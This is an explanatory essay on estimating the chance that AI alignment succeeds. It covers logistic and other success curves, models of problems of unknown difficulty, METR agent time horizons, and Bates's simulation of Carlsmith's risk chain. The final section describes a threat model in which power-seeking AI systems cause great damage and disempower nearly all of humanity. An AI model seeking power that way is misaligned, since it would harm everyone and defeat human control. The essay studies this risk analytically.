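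One participant in the thread doubted that log-odds were useful, since they had never seen an argument about alignment's chances that was rigorous enough for the mathematics to help. The doubt is reasonable, because the model requires values for m, T and s to produce a probability, and the result is very sensitive to them.

### How the parameters change the answer

The probability depends only on (m − T)/s, so lowering the threshold T by one unit has the same effect as raising research quality m by one unit. If corrigibility turned out to be an easy solution, as some people hope, T would be lower.

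The scale s matters just as much, though people seldom argue about it. Suppose four people agree that the centre is 4.6 units below the threshold and disagree only about s.

| Scale s | Log-odds (m − T)/s | Chance of success | Bits gained by raising m one unit | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9.2 | 0.01% | 2.89 | 0.07% |
| 1 | −4.6 | 1.0% | 1.44 | 2.7% |
| 2 | −2.3 | 9.1% | 0.72 | 14.2% |
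| 4 | −1.15 | 24.0% | 0.36 | 28.9% |

An eightfold increase in the scale raises the chance of success by a factor of about 2,400. A larger s makes research quality less predictable, so quality that would almost certainly fall short of the threshold with a small s could easily exceed it with a large one. When the centre is above the threshold, a larger s instead lowers the chance of success. If m is 4.6 units above T, the same four scales give success probabilities of 99.99, 99, 91 and 76 percent.

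The table also shows a limit to Christiano's claim. The bits gained from an advance do not depend on T, but they do depend on the scale, s, so optimists and pessimists will agree on the number of bits only if they also agree on s. Someone who sets s at 0.5 assigns eight times as many bits to one unit of progress as someone who sets it at 4, even though that unit raises the first person's chance of success by only 0.06 percentage points and the second person's by 4.9.

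A forecaster's probability also doesn't determine their scale. A 1 percent chance of success could mean that m is 4.6 units below the threshold with a scale of 1, or 46 units below with a scale of 10. One more unit of quality adds 1.44 bits to the log-odds if the scale is 1, but only 0.14 if it is 10. Two people who both say "1 percent" can therefore disagree tenfold about how much the next advance would help.

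Christiano considers only research that moves the centre, m, but some choices would change the spread, s. If the probability of success is 1 percent, doubling s raises it to 9 percent, as much as halving the distance from m to the threshold, T, would. In the model, falling just short is as bad as falling far short, so a pessimist should favour unusual projects with unpredictable results, even if their typical result is no better than that of ordinary research. An optimist who puts m above T should prefer dependable work, because a wider spread would then make failure more likely.

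### If the distribution is not logistic

The gain in log-odds is constant only because the model assumes that Q has a logistic distribution. If every unit of m adds the same log-odds, then the success curve is logistic, and so is the distribution of Q. Assuming a logistic distribution is therefore equivalent to assuming a constant gain, and under any other distribution the gain would vary.

Two alternatives are the normal distribution, which makes extreme values rarer, and the Cauchy distribution, which makes them much more common. Under the Cauchy distribution the chance of success is

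p = 1/2 + arctan((m − T)/g)/π

where g is its scale. For a fair comparison, the distributions below have the same centre and the same middle half. Each gives a 50 percent chance of success when m equals T and a 25 percent chance when m is 1.1 units below it.

| m − T | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1: chance of success | 26.9% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| −1: bits from one more unit | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
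| −4.6: chance of success | 1.0% | 0.24% | 7.5% |
| −4.6: bits from one more unit | 1.44 | 2.53 | 0.37 |
| −9.2: chance of success | 0.01% | 0.0000008% | 3.8% |
| −9.2: bits from one more unit | 1.44 | 4.89 | 0.17 |

The choice of distribution hardly matters one unit below the threshold. At 9.2 units below, the chance of success is about one in 10,000 under the logistic distribution, one in 120 million under the normal and one in 26 under the Cauchy.

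The number of bits gained by moving towards the threshold also depends on the distribution. Far below the threshold, each step of a given size multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor if the distribution is logistic. If it is normal, the same step multiplies the odds by more when taken further away, so the people furthest from the threshold gain the most bits. If it is Cauchy, the chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold, so doubling the chance requires covering half the remaining distance.

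The result of Christiano's example depends on the distribution. An advance that lowers the optimist's risk from 20 to 10 percent would lower the pessimist's from 99 percent to 97.8 under the logistic distribution, 97.0 under the normal and 98.9 under the Cauchy. The optimist values the advance at 1.17 bits under all three, while the pessimist values it at 1.17, 1.60 and 0.08 bits respectively. Under the Cauchy, their valuations differ by a factor of about 15.

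One can argue for each shape. If the quality of research is the sum of many small, independent contributions, its distribution should be roughly normal, at least near the centre. If researchers try many independent approaches and only the best one counts, while the threshold depends on the hardest of many independent obstacles, the difference between quality and threshold could be approximately logistic. If the field relies on a few shared assumptions that could turn out to be badly wrong or unexpectedly fruitful, extreme results should be more common than under a normal distribution.

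None of these stories is based on data. Humanity may get only one attempt at aligning superintelligence, which is too few to determine the shape of a distribution. A success would show that Q was above T, which all three distributions allow. Until then, the distribution describes someone's uncertainty, and that person has to choose how much probability to assign to very good and very bad results.

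### Success curves for AI tasks

AI systems' success at ordinary tasks offers a useful comparison, because researchers can measure it thousands of times. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gives AI agents software tasks and records how often they succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits the results for each agent with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

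Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the agent's "time horizon", meaning the human time for tasks it completes with 50% probability, and β sets the steepness of the curve. This is Christiano's formula with log h as the centre, log t as the threshold and 1/β as the scale. Each doubling of the horizon adds β bits, however long the task is. But unlike alignment researchers, METR has an estimate of every threshold and can repeat the attempts, typically eight times for each of about 230 tasks.

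A rival formula drops the logistic curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work, so its success rate halves with every additional h minutes:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The curve is exponential, like radioactive decay, so once h is known, it gives the agent's success rate on tasks of any length. For example, the agent should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon.

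If the exponential form applied to alignment, the value of a research advance would depend on the starting chance of success. Suppose success means getting through a long series of steps without a fatal mistake, and an advance halves the rate of such mistakes. The new chance of success is then the square root of the old one. A pessimist's estimate rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, a gain of 3.46 bits, while an optimist's rises from 80 percent to 89 percent, a gain of 1.08 bits.

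In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted exponential and logistic curves to 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 computational mathematics problems. For GPT-5.4, the strongest system they tested, the exponential curve crosses 50 percent at 4.07 hours of human time and the logistic curve at 4.28. They regard the logistic form as convenient and do not claim that it describes how reasoning fails.

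The two curves diverge quickly on harder problems. According to Holmes and Schmitt, the strongest systems reach 80 percent success on problems that take humans between 1 and 1.35 hours. With those figures, the logistic curve gives GPT-5.4 a 6 to 11 percent chance of solving a 40-hour problem, and the exponential curve gives it about 0.1 percent. Only three or four of the 50 problems took humans longer than the horizons of the strongest systems, so there was little data to show which curve is more accurate.

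The same difficulty arises at the easy end. Hamilton (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with a Weibull curve, a generalisation of the exponential in which the rate of fatal mistakes can rise or fall during a task. Each curve was the better fit for seven of the 14 language models. They gave almost the same horizons for success rates between 20 and 80 percent, but very different ones above 99 percent. Ord pointed out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but accepts that it does not fit the data better.

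More data on easy tasks would not necessarily settle the success rate on hard ones, because in a two-parameter curve the fit at one end affects the other. In a March note, METR (2026) tried a range of curves, including the Cauchy, on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50 percent horizon. In one check, METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under a logistic curve, failure on a trivial task is nearly impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much shallower, which raises its predictions for long tasks. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to correct those predictions.

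The alternatives METR considered reasonable changed this model's 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 percent horizon by a factor of two. Larger disagreements appear when analysts account for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR overstates 80 percent horizons about tenfold because very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. METR researchers replied that fitting a curve to all the tasks together already captures most of this variation in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's.

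The existing tasks are not enough to fit any curve for still higher success rates. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken or wrongly scored. A forecaster who puts the chance of aligning superintelligence at 1 or 99 percent is also making a claim about the end of a curve, but has no scored attempts to fit it to.

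The unit on the horizontal axis is another problem. METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated how difficulty changes with task length, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures they used. They saw no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship in the rest of the data to continue for longer tasks. Christiano's model has the same problem because it needs a unit of research quality that is worth the same at every point on the scale, and nobody has defined one.

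Even a perfectly measured curve would not show why agents fail. Hamilton's Weibull fits suggested that an agent's rate of fatal mistakes falls as a task goes on, which persuaded Ord to give up his earlier proposal of a constant rate. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a METR-style logistic curve with β below 1 could come from a constant, falling or rising rate, because tasks also differ in difficulty. The agent fails the hardest tasks early, and the ones it survives are easier on average, so the rate seems to fall even if it is constant within each task. In a simulation with constant rates and tasks of unequal difficulty, Zhao obtained a Weibull shape of 0.53, which an analyst would normally interpret as a steeply falling rate.

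Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. If an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of the same length, the tasks must differ. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of falling rates. For five of the most capable models in the older of two data releases, Zhao found evidence against falling rates, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. The method requires at least two runs of each task.

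## Success against a problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, built a different threshold model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It uses money and researchers' time, which already have units, whereas nobody has defined a unit of research quality. Each problem in the model has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it completely. Spending less than D solves none of it.

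The model is for problems that people need to solve only once and cannot easily compare with others. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody knows how hard these are, even to within a factor of ten. By contrast, anyone could make a fairly good estimate of the cost of giving every child a laptop.

If people knew D, the chance of success would jump from 0 to 100 percent when total effort reached D. Since they don't, the chance that a total effort E will be enough is the probability that D is no larger than E, which rises gradually as E grows. The rise is gradual only because people are uncertain about D, and the problem itself still has a single threshold. For alignment, E is all the useful work that people do before someone builds superintelligence.

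### Why the returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt starts from extreme ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a problem has no more reason to measure it in hours than in centuries, so their beliefs should have the same shape in either unit. Statisticians call such a starting belief a scale-free prior, and it has to follow a power law. Once people have spent z₀ without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z₀. This leaves a Pareto distribution:

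P(D > E) = (z₀/E)^α

The shape parameter α sets how quickly very large difficulties become unlikely. The chance that the next doubling of total effort will solve the problem is 1 − 2^(−α), however much work people have already done. That is 50 percent if α is 1 and about 7 percent if α is 0.1. Cotton-Barratt saw no way to work out α from first principles, but hoped to estimate it from a broad class of problems that people have solved.

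People rarely know this little about a real problem. The Pareto distribution implies that a solution could come at any minute, even though researchers may be able to see that they are nowhere near one. It also implies that enough effort would solve any problem. One reader objected by asking how long someone should practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes the problem is solvable, so people should multiply its results by the probability that it is.

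He also gives an argument that requires less ignorance. Suppose someone is unsure even of the order of magnitude, so that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. If they plot their beliefs against the logarithm of difficulty, they should get a wide, smooth hump. Any short stretch of a wide hump is nearly flat, so Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a flat, or log-uniform, distribution between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y:

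P(D ≤ E) = log(E/x) / log(y/x)

Within that range, each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, so returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt admits that the approximation is crude and that no distribution can be flat everywhere.

A similar pattern can appear in a whole field. If the difficulty of its problems is spread widely over a logarithmic scale, each doubling of effort should solve about the same number of them. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites supporting data on drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research. According to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tends to treat the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but for the charity evaluator GiveWell it modeled benefit as proportional to total spending raised to the power 0.625.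 Under that model, each doubling of spending adds about 54 percent more benefit than the one before. Evidence about fields does little to show whether alignment will behave like a field, where partial progress has value, or like one problem with one threshold.

### What extra effort adds

The log-uniform formula also gives the value of extra work. Raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ increases the chance of success by

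log(z₁/z₀) / log(y/x)

provided that both amounts lie between x and y. The numerator depends on how large the increase is relative to the work people would do anyway, and the denominator on how uncertain they are about the difficulty.

| Ratio of highest to lowest plausible difficulty | Points added by doubling total effort | Points added by 10 percent more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
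| 10,000 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Suppose that everyone else will spend 10,000 researcher-years on alignment, a new programme would add 1,000, and its planner's best guess is that the problem needs 10,500. A planner who treats this guess as certain will expect the programme to raise the chance of success from 0 to 100 percent. If the difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere in a hundredfold range, the programme adds only 2.1 percentage points, and in a millionfold range it adds 0.7. The best guess may be sensible in all three cases, but it is a mistake to ignore how far off it could be.

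An extra 0.7 points could still be worth 1,000 researcher-years if failure would be catastrophic. In a smaller field, where everyone else spent only 1,000 researcher-years, the same programme would double the total and add 5 to 15 points.

Under the flat distribution, oddly, each failed doubling of effort raises the chance that the next one will succeed. If D could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000, the first doubling has a 5 percent chance of solving the problem. After 1,000 units of failed effort, the next doubling has a 10 percent chance, and after 100,000 it has a 30 percent chance. The solution seems to get closer because failure eliminates the easy possibilities while the upper limit, y, stays fixed. After enough failure, a sensible person would start to doubt y as well.

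### From unknown difficulty to the logistic curve

The flat distribution also has sharp edges. Below x success is impossible, and above y it is certain. A more natural choice is a distribution with a peak and two tails. If the logarithm of D has a logistic distribution, then D itself has a log-logistic distribution. With median M and shape k,

P(D ≤ E) = 1 / (1 + (E/M)^(−k))

and the odds of success are

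odds = (E/M)^k

This is the logistic success curve with the logarithm of effort on the horizontal axis. Doubling the effort multiplies the odds by 2^k, which adds k bits to the log odds. The scale in Christiano's threshold model corresponds to 1/k. The upper tail of the difficulty distribution is approximately Pareto, with α equal to k.

In this version, each additional bit of log-odds takes more effort than the one before. If k is 1, the first additional bit requires people to double their effort, and the tenth requires them to double an effort already 512 times the original. A pessimist who needs ten bits may therefore be counting on far more effort than ten projects like the first would take.

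Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent condition limits how steep the curve can be. The likeliest tenfold range in a log-logistic distribution is the one centred on M, and the probability that it contains D is at most 30 percent only if k is no more than about 0.54. For a log-uniform distribution, the same condition requires y to be at least about 2,150 times x. The two distributions then agree in the middle and disagree at the ends:

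| Chance of success now | After doubling effort, log-logistic | After doubling effort, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 59.0% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 100% |

Logarithmic returns therefore describe the middle of a logistic curve well, but they are a poor guide for someone who puts the chance of success at 1 percent. In the flat model, that estimate places them just past the lower edge, where the next doubling brings a large gain.

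Under the log-logistic formula, a 1 percent chance of success implies that the median difficulty is far greater than the available effort, by a factor that depends on k. If k is 2, the middle half of the difficulty distribution spans a factor of three, and the median difficulty must be about 10 times the available effort. If k is 0.54, the middle half spans a factor of about 60, and the median must be about 5,100 times the available effort. For a 99 percent chance, the available effort must exceed the median difficulty by the same factors. People who are very uncertain about the difficulty can still hold extreme estimates, but only if they think the median difficulty is very far above or below the available effort.

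### Kwa's limit on how intractable a problem can be

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. Tractability here means the expected fraction of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it. For an all-or-nothing problem, the natural reading of this fraction is the increase in the probability of solving it.

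Kwa's baseline is a 10 percent chance of solving a problem with each doubling of resources. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved after one doubling, and people rarely find an important, neglected problem that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10 percent chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he expects humanity would have far more than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

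The log-uniform model shows why the lower limit of these rates is plausible. At a gain of 10 points per doubling, the plausible difficulties span ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. At 1 point per doubling, they span 100 doublings, or a factor of about 10³⁰. If the easiest case took one hour, the hardest would take everyone now alive about 14 quadrillion years of work without a break. People who call a problem intractable probably mean that it is likely to be impossible, and hardly any mean that its difficulty spans such a wide range. A problem with a 90 percent chance of being impossible, and a 10-point gain per doubling if it is possible, also gives a gain of 1 point per doubling.

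Kwa cites as evidence for logarithmic returns that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. If the percentage refers to conjectures that are still open, this is the Pareto model again. For example, using invented figures, if mathematicians settle 1 percent of the open conjectures a year and total effort grows by 3 percent a year, each doubling of effort settles about 21 percent of those remaining.

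Kwa also lists exceptions. Some problems do not have logarithmic returns, such as clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a garden, where each load takes about the same effort. Others are impossible, or nobody has a way to start on them. On the last kind, Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that researchers at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no "attack" on them.

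One reader connected Hamming's remark with Rob Bensinger's statement that MIRI does not see "a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If MIRI is right, alignment is one of Kwa's exceptions, and his lower limit does not apply. The limit also fails for anyone who uses a logistic curve and puts success near 1 percent, because one doubling may then add less than half a percentage point. Kwa's argument is a much stronger objection to pessimism based only on how hard alignment seems than to pessimism based on a specific reason to think that nobody has made a start.

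### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of Kwa's examples, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers compiled the code and ran several independent checkers on it, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are both correct.

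Kwa was right that the problem was solvable with enough resources, but it is much harder to say whether those resources came to 1,000 times the earlier effort. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis before a mathematician and an AI system finished the proof within a few months of working together. The multiple would depend on whether effort is measured in hours of human work, hours of machine work or dollars. Cotton-Barratt had warned that treating all resources as interchangeable is a simplification, and AI labour makes it a more serious one.

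Experts had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved for much longer. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that he had never thought he would live to see a proof of even the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI announced such a proof on 6 October, and Keating found the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Some forecasters had probably not updated their answers for a while, so the true expectation was somewhat earlier.

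Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent, about 11 bits below even odds, and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Suppose a forecaster was 90 percent confident in the reasoning behind that figure, and thought the chance was 5 percent if the reasoning was wrong. The overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.55 percent. This modest doubt about the reasoning would have raised the forecast elevenfold, to just above Claude's 0.5 percent threshold.

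This is one case, chosen as an example because it was famous. It shows that experts can be badly wrong about how far away a solution is, but they could just as easily have thought it was much closer than it was. Success was also unusually easy to recognise. Cotton-Barratt's method of ruling out difficulties below the effort already spent assumes that people would notice if they had solved the problem. Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in hours, but no equivalent exists for checking whether a superintelligent system is aligned.

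The aftermath illustrates why he limits the model to problems that people solve once. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed with a full set of computer checks that it proves the same theorems. The second solution took only days because the first had shown where to look.

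### Averaging over uncertain difficulty

A forecaster who puts the chance of alignment succeeding at 1 percent may have reached that figure from single best guesses for the problem's difficulty and the effort available. If those guesses could be wrong, the overall probability is the average of the success curve over all the values that difficulty and effort might take.

Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the log-odds is normally distributed around the best guess. The table uses natural logarithms, so a standard deviation of 2 means the odds could easily be 7.4 times higher or lower than the central figure, and a standard deviation of 4 means a factor of 55. If k is 1, uncertainty about the median difficulty by the same factors would produce this much uncertainty on its own.

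| Chance of success at the best guess | Average, standard deviation 2 | Average, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 20.3% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 79.7% | 69.2% |
| 99% | 95.6% | 85.3% |

The average moves towards 50 percent because the curve is flat at the ends. From 1 percent, dividing the odds by 7.4 lowers the chance of success to 0.14 percent, a loss of less than one percentage point. Multiplying them by 7.4 raises it to 6.9 percent, a gain of almost six points. With a standard deviation of 2, about three quarters of the 4.4 percent average comes from the most favourable sixth of cases. The same effect means that an optimist whose best guess implies a 10 percent risk of failure should put the overall risk at about 20 percent if the standard deviation is 2, and about 31 percent if it is 4.

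Uncertainty about difficulty therefore brings forecasters' estimates closer together. Best guesses of 1 and 90 percent differ 891-fold in odds. Averaging over the possible difficulties shrinks that gap to about 85-fold if both forecasters have a standard deviation of 2, and to about 13-fold if both have 4. They still disagree about the most likely difficulty, but each gives some weight to cases in which the other is right.

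Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty also gives pessimists more reason to work on it. Doubling the odds of success raises a chance known to be 1 percent to about 2 percent. If 1 percent is only the central guess, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, doubling the odds in every case raises the average chance from 4.4 to 7.2 percent, nearly three times the gain.

Averaging over possible difficulties suits only a forecaster whose figure depends on a single best guess. Someone who reached 1 percent after considering many possible difficulties has already averaged and should not do so again. In the log-logistic model, averaging over an uncertain median has much the same effect as choosing a smaller k. Forecasters also need to average the probabilities, because averaging the log-odds would return the original 1 percent. A published estimate of a 1.6 percent risk depends on a similar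 choice between geometric and arithmetic means.

A pessimist could reject the symmetrical distribution and hold that the chance of success is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, because correcting any plausible mistake in their reasoning would lower the estimate. The average is then about 0.5 percent. This position is coherent, but it requires an argument that alignment can't turn out to be much easier than expected, just as the optimist needs an argument that it can't turn out to be much harder.

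### When confidence about difficulty is justified

People can often estimate confidently when they have done similar work before. A proofreader may misjudge the time needed for one page, but the errors largely cancel over a 100,000-word book. Confident estimates are rarely possible for research problems. Cotton-Barratt notes that people can often divide a research problem into smaller questions, but one of these may contain nearly all the difficulty, so they can infer little about the remaining work from quick progress on the others.

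A lower limit on a problem's difficulty can justify a very low estimate of success, even when the rest of the problem is poorly understood. One of Kwa's readers gave the example of finding and distributing a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on the problem, but doubling a budget of $1 million would not have solved it, because distributing doses to billions of people costs far more. Doubling a budget of $100 billion could have made a real difference. A pessimist about alignment could argue the same way by identifying a necessary step that takes 20 years and showing that superintelligence will arrive in five.

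A known upper limit on a problem's difficulty can justify a very high estimate of success. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people already know how to solve with a slow, repetitive method that takes 100,000 units of resources. A faster method may exist, but anyone with 100,000 units will succeed even if it doesn't. For alignment, the equivalent would be a method that people have good reason to expect to work on superintelligent systems, and that takes no more resources than developers are able and willing to commit.

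Past failure to solve a problem is weaker evidence against future success than it seems. Kwa and his readers discussed a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One participant thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1 percent, since the pupil might find a trick. This participant thought that going below 0.1 percent would require special evidence, such as knowing that the great mathematician John Conway had failed to solve it. Another thought that less than 1 percent was reasonable for a pupil who had tried every available tool and could not learn new ones. They disagreed about which situation is more like real research, where a whole academic field can keep learning.

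Failure to solve a problem can mean that the problem is hard or that people have tried the wrong approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models these possibilities separately. A researcher in his model can pay to think of a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the researcher cannot tell which. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, which can happen at any moment and tends to happen sooner if the problem is easy.

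If the researcher knows the difficulty, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then abandon it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the researcher should return to old approaches, because the problem looks harder once the second approach also fails, and the first failure is then weaker evidence that the first approach was flawed. The researcher should also spend longer on existing approaches before looking for each new one.

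Wu's equations also show how much a run of failures reveals about difficulty. If each approach has a probability ν of being valid, the chance that K units of work on one approach will fail is

S(K) = 1 − ν + νe^(−λK)

where λ is the rate at which valid approaches succeed. Each failed approach multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by the value of S(K) for a hard problem divided by its value for an easy one.

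Suppose that half of all approaches are valid, that λ is 1 for a hard problem and 2 for an easy one, and that the two are equally likely at the start. One unit of failed work on each of five approaches raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 72 percent. After five units of failed work on each, the probability falls back to 51 percent. By then a valid approach would almost certainly have succeeded whether the problem was hard or easy, so all five approaches were probably flawed.

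With these numbers, a researcher would need at least 25 failed approaches to become 99 percent confident that the problem is hard, even after spending the most informative amount of time on each. If "hard" meant impossible, each fully explored approach that failed would double the odds of impossibility, and seven would be enough. Both counts assume that the approaches are independent, and ten research agendas that rely on the same idea may provide little more evidence than one.

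MIRI's failure to find a promising approach is evidence that alignment is hard, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many different approaches MIRI and others have tried. A pessimist who can point to only a few failed approaches needs an argument that rules out many others at once, for example by showing that they all depend on the same false assumption.

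## Bates's estimate of a 1.6 percent risk

Averaging over an uncertain difficulty moves extreme estimates towards 50 percent. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates (2022) took uncertainty into account, and the estimated risk seemed to move the other way, from 18.7 percent to 1.6 percent. Both figures are estimates of the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity and so ruins its long-term prospects. They assume that someone eventually builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

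Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, invited challenges to its views on AI. The Fund put the risk at 15 percent and gave 3 percent as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its direction. In 2023 the essay won a $25,000 third prize in a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

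### Carlsmith's chain of steps

Bates looked for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each step a probability. He found eleven, but ten were reviews that assigned new probabilities to the steps in the eleventh, a report by Carlsmith.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He divides the route from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole chain occurs:

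0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The two lowest probabilities reduce the result most. Carlsmith gave only a 40 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, because developers might remove a lot of power-seeking in training and catch more of it in tests. He also gave a 40 percent chance that the power-seeking would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone. This step applies only after the systems have caused about a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might bring them under control at that point.

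He had limited confidence in the 5 percent estimate. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. He also called the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For instance, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive.

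Bates removed the 2070 deadline and the step about whether people can build such systems. He added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task. He then asked readers of three online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
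|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | assumed |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | – | 62.5% |
| Systems in use end up in situations where they can do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| Their power grows until nearly everyone is disempowered | 40% | 57.0% |
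| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% |

The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their average was 23.2 percent, fairly close to the product of the steps.

### How the simulation works

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations when plausible estimates imply that the galaxy should contain many. In a simple example, the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is the product of nine numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to their average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine numbers at random many times,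 the galaxy came out empty 21 percent of the time, because sometimes several of the numbers were so small that even 100 billion stars were not enough to produce a civilisation.

They applied the same idea to published estimates by picking one estimate of each quantity at random and multiplying them. Bates did this with his survey, drawing one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. He repeated the process 5,000 times. A single run could combine one person's view of alignment with someone else's view of whether people could contain a dangerous AI.

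Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, so Bates concludes that humanity more likely than not lives in a world with a risk that low. About 5 percent of the runs gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, was 9.65 percent. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each risk to log-odds, averaging those, and converting the average back to a probability.

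A risk of 1.6 percent means odds of about 61:1 of avoiding this catastrophe, and a risk of 9.65 percent means odds of about 9:1. The choice of average therefore changes the odds by 2.7 doublings, even though the simulated data are the same.

### Why most of the simulated risks are low

Six steps with a probability of 60 percent each multiply to 4.7 percent. Changing one step to 10 percent lowers the result to 0.8 percent, while changing it to 100 percent raises the result only to 7.8 percent. A low draw can therefore reduce the result by a much larger factor than a high draw can increase it.

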